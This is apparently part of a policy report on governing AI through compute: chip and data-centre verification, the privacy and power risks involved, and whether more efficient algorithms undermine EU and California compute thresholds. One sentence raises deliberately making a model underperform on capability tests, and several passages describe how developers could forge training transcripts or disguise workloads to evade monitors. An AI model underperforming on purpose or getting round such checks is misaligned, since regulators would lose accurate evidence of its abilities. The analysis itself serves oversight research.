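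The comparison with nuclear inspection understates one difficulty of inspecting chips. Thierer quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who points out that uranium and centrifuges have very few uses, while computing power has an almost limitless number. A chip inspector has to find out something about the work itself, whereas a nuclear inspector can account for a power station's fuel without knowing who uses the electricity.

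### What remains unsolved

The formula assumes the transcripts are genuine, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Shavit's reruns build on "proof of learning", a 2021 method for proving who trained a model, and other researchers have published ways to fool it. Catching a forged transcript is even harder, because the forger knows the real one and may be willing to spend more compute on the forgery than on the original run.

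A partial defence is to make the Prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, because it cannot yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so much of the data does not exist in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which makes this gap more serious than it was in 2023.

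The firmware also has to distinguish AI training from climate models and other scientific work that AI chips can run, and Shavit found no straightforward way to do this. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. This is a large concession, since a dishonest developer would put the forbidden run on the exempt chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can now identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but that figure comes from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work.

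Older chips are the other gap. In 2023 Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features and perhaps could not be upgraded. Far more chips now exist, and no government appears to have required logging firmware on any of them. The system behind the inspection figures above would therefore work only if chipmakers and owners adopted it almost everywhere.

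### Verification hardware in 2026

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are for use. Cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of power use are ready now. Secure counting of operations on the chip and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research, and they are among the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most. H100s already have operation counters, but the designers meant them for debugging, and owners can access them through the firmware. They might be good enough for a regulator overseeing cooperative companies, but not for checking a hostile state.

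Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip metering, and another 4 years to get it into enough chips. Even if they started today, the metering would not be widespread before 2032.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's cables instead of its chips. A gateway device would hash all the data entering and leaving the data centre and send only the hashes to a verifier. The verifier could later pick hashes at random, and the party being checked would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work accounts for those hashes. If that party misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

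The device removes the need for a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the Prover a copy of everything that goes to the Verifier, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes get out. The device also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites technical fields where a cheat could hide data. It would work with existing chips, so operators could fit it to data centres with older hardware.

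So far this is only a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but would not directly stop the run. It relies on physical monitoring to rule out hidden cables or transmitters, and cannot help with undeclared data centres.

Storing the records needed for these checks also creates a privacy risk. The operator has to keep the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, and for a chatbot company that data includes customers' questions and the model's answers. The Verifier would not see them directly, but the company would hold a much larger archive of private conversations, which a court could demand or a hacker could steal.

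### Privacy and power

Advocates of compute governance accept that it carries risks. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Sastry, Heim and co-authors, concede that it "could also introduce new societal risks". The full paper proposes five guardrails:

- exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing;
- use methods that preserve privacy;
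- reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting in advance;
- review regularly which technologies the controls cover;
- add legal safeguards against abuse, such as judicial review.

The exemption for small-scale computing does the most to protect ordinary people. Howard argues that it also makes the rules useless, but they can probably still work for the largest models for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than gaming cards. The essay defends Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for joint US and Chinese control of AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

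The exemption may not be permanent, however. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A would consider capping production or redesigning consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Neither measure would involve searching anyone's laptop, but both would bring consumer devices under the rules.

Privacy methods do much less to limit a government's power over AI training. A hash can stop officials from reading a company's model, but it has no effect on what they allow the company to train. The trusted cluster could check any rule that someone can write as a program, so a government could use it to forbid models that design cyberweapons, or models trained on banned political books. Shavit replies that the scheme cannot reach small-scale training, which limits what an authoritarian government could do with it, and that it requires the Prover's continuing consent.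 That consent is a stronger safeguard between two states that can each withdraw than between a company and its own regulator, because the company has much less choice.

Some versions of the design also create new ways to control chips. In one, the chip sends each hash to a central server and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it. Whoever runs the server could halt the chip by not replying, which is very close to the kill switch that Nvidia rejects. A government that wanted only verification could avoid this by choosing a version that stores the hashes on the chip. Plan A goes beyond verification and would eventually let either the United States or China stop the chips at any time.

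In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with US controls on drugs such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. He helped write the AI Futures Project's earlier AI 2027 scenario, so his account is a friendly one. He guesses that Plan A would put chipmaking among the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries without much effect on anyone else's freedom. The comparison answers the charge of mass surveillance fairly well. It is less convincing about government power, because control over Xanax doesn't give a government control over a general-purpose technology.

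The better reply is that power may concentrate even without rules. Shavit argues that the public should already worry about private companies that hold huge numbers of chips with little oversight, and Astral Codex Ten expects an unregulated race to leave one company, or that company and its government, in charge. Plan A tries to spread power by requiring developers to publish their research and by sharing compute among more countries, but it would also ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The essay admits that a less idealistic government could pass the ban and drop the parts that spread power, which is very close to the outcome Howard fears.

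The objection about power is therefore strongest against licences, bans and remote switches, and fairly weak against a duty to report large clusters, which gives officials no veto over anyone's work. Howard even favours some disclosure rules, though for AI connected to sensitive infrastructure rather than for training. But a government that already had a directory of every chip and a way to check what each one was used for would need little else to add a licence, and only courts, legislatures and voters could stop it.

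## Whether more efficient algorithms make compute thresholds obsolete

Small training runs are harder for inspectors and satellites to catch than large ones, and every year developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. The third objection to compute tracking builds on this trend:

1. Each year, developers need less training compute to reach a given level of ability.
2. A fixed compute threshold therefore comes to miss models that lawmakers wanted it to catch.
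3. Tracking compute is therefore pointless.

More efficient algorithms do reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Whether a compute threshold then fails depends on what lawmakers want it to cover. Even if it did fail, there would still be good reasons to know who holds the largest clusters.

### What the two thresholds do

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu). Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's abilities are too limited to pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models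 as posing one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

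California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law bans a model for crossing its threshold.

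### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency in two main ways. The simpler way is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measure how quickly the compute required falls. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates ability to compute and release date.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. A 2024 estimate is threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6-, 10- or 20-fold a year, depending on the method. The highest headline figure, 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It is an average across levels of ability, weighted by the author's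 judgement, and the median from the same work is 16. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The intervals are so wide because developers often don't disclose their training compute, and each trend therefore rests on a few estimated points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A trend based on those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves more than 200 million times a year. The estimates also miss some of the gains from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training run.

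Making a finished model cheaper to use does not in itself reduce the compute that a training run needs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that prices at a fixed level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, but prices also reflect hardware costs and profit margins. For inference efficiency alone, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a main estimate that works out to about 3.2 times a year.

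Suppose that a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today and that the requirement falls threefold a year. After three years a developer needs

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below both thresholds. Other rates give very different answers. The last column shows how many H100s, working at 30% of their theoretical speed, could finish the run in 90 days.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed |
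| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 43,000 |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,400 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,600 |
| 10 times | 10^23 FLOP | 43 |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1 |

Satellites could reliably find only the 43,000-chip site.

The bottom two rows may be too pessimistic. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between them, but their designs don't look different enough to explain it. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gap, and scale may account for more of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains generally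 grow with the size of the run, small developers benefit less than they would at the headline rates. The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

Even so, the objection's first step is sound. At the low end of Ho's range, the compute requirement would halve each year, falling to an eighth in three years.

### How a capable model can stay below the line

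Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds could soon be obsolete. One reason she gave is that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute.

The most important of these is probably extra inference, which lets a model work for longer on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb: multiplying inference by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or roughly five. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with

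10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP,

or nearly 10^27. On paper, such a model is below both thresholds.

Extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point. Someone who uses 10,000 times as much compute on each task can also do only one ten-thousandth as many tasks with the same chips. That would rule out a mass-market product, but not a few important tasks such as planning a cyberattack.

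Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute a developer could save by reusing existing models. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, and similar methods can save up to about 90%. Enlarging an existing model instead of starting again can save 20 to 76%. They recommend that regulators account for these savings when applying a threshold, so that a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might count as if it had taken 2 × 10^26.

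Distillation is a limited loophole because the new model needs a capable teacher. The first model to reach a new level of ability can't get there through distillation, and usually needs a training run large enough to exceed the threshold. But once that model exists, its abilities can spread to models trained below the threshold, and a regulator has no authority over a teacher trained in another country.

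### New abilities and old ones

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models still need the most compute. Developers with the largest clusters benefit from better algorithms too, and use the savings to build more capable models.

The overall trend supports compute thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and that the largest have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. But GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The same article predicted that GPT-6 would reverse this. A comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as another example of frontier ability reached with less compute.

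The reply works only if a threshold is meant to warn of new abilities. In that case officials need to watch the largest training runs, however large they become, and greater efficiency is no reason to lower the threshold. But if the threshold is meant to control one known ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, it has to keep falling because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling.

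Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several tests. This suggests that a threshold at the frontier gives society perhaps a year's warning before an ability becomes widely available. It doesn't show that hobbyists can train such models, since training a model takes far more compute than running it.

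Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds on similarly modest grounds. They call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it predicts a model's error rate in training, which predicts ability, which predicts risk, and each prediction is imperfect. They would use it only as a first filter to select models for closer study, and would base the safeguards a developer needs on the results. Compute suits that job because it is easy to measure and verify, and developers can estimate it before training begins.

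They advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. That advice is now outdated, as GPT-5 shows how much a developer can gain from the later stages of training. California's law and the EU's guidance both count more than the main run, which looks like the better choice in 2026.

### Too many models above the line

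A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because developers keep building larger ones and ordinary products eventually exceed a level that only frontier models once reached. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will do so. They project that total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year, assume that 30 to 40% of it goes into training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

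| Training compute | Count in April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 (90% interval) | Forecast for end of 2028 (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Evidence on the current numbers is less precise. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it. The forecast may be too low because it relies on a database that includes only notable models. But some models above 10^25 FLOP are never released in Europe, so they aren't subject to EU law.

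The Commission's unit for evaluating models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the 2026 forecast is right and most of the models are on sale in Europe, the unit has about two models per staff member and would have more than four by the end of 2028.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would cover fewer models but let more efficient ones through. The current EU threshold covers a growing number of unremarkable models, and a capable model built with distillation or heavy inference can still fall below it.

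### Clusters still matter

A model threshold determines which models get scrutiny, while tracking clusters shows who could train or run AI on a large scale. A list of large clusters would therefore be just as accurate if the EU abolished its model threshold.

More efficient algorithms make a large cluster more powerful. By Tadepalli's main estimate for inference, the same chips could do about 3.2 times as much work of the same quality after a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Someone with one graphics card may be able to run a very capable model, but running a million copies of it takes an enormous number of chips.

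Those copies could also do AI research. Tadepalli models whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own improvement with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, and finds that they do in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are very uncertain. In the model, a developer's supply of automated researchers depends on its inference compute, which is a good reason to know who has the most. Automated research could also make the compute needed for training fall even faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover a large share of compute from the start or expand over time.

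Growing use of inference strengthens the case for tracking who holds compute, but not for tracking individual data centres. Ord notes that developers can spread inference across many sites much more easily than training, which makes it harder to track frontier AI by monitoring the largest data centres. A useful register would add up all the compute an owner holds or rents, which the cluster report under Executive Order 14110 did not do.

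Tracking clusters can't stop a small group from training a model that needs only 43 chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if, for example, one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. That is right about preventing such a model from being trained, but officials would still want to know who had enough computing power to run a million copies of it.

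### Possible repairs

The proposed repairs address different faults:

| Repair | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the threshold | Catches known abilities as they get cheaper | Covers many more harmless models and small developers |
| Raise the threshold | Shortens the list | Misses more models that are capable for their size |
| Tie the threshold to the largest run so far | Keeps the list short and near the frontier | Stops covering older abilities that are still dangerous |
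| Test each model's abilities | Measures something much closer to risk | Comes late, costs more and is open to cheating |
| Cover developers by revenue or spending | Covers a big company's models whatever compute they used | Misses a small company with a distilled model |

Tying the threshold to the largest training run looks like the best way to set it for early warning. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run would apply to about 15 new models a year through 2028, few enough for a small office to examine properly. Officials would need to know the size of the largest run, and reports from developers and cluster owners would help them find out.

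Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter, and then tests of ability as the main criterion for safeguards. Tests would make a poor first filter because testers can easily overlook an ability, results change with small differences in wording, and a developer could make a model underperform on purpose. Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, but advised regulators not to use it yet because there is no agreed way to measure it.

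California already bases its heaviest duties on a developer's revenue as well as on training compute. A rule based on revenue alone would have covered GPT-5 however little compute OpenAI had used. But it would also burden a large company whose models pose little risk, and it could miss a well-funded newcomer with no sales unless the law also counted spending.

Timing is another reason to keep some measure of compute. Developers have to protect a model's weights from theft during training, before a regulator can test the finished model. Planned compute and the developer's size are both known before training begins, so a law can use either to impose security duties in time.
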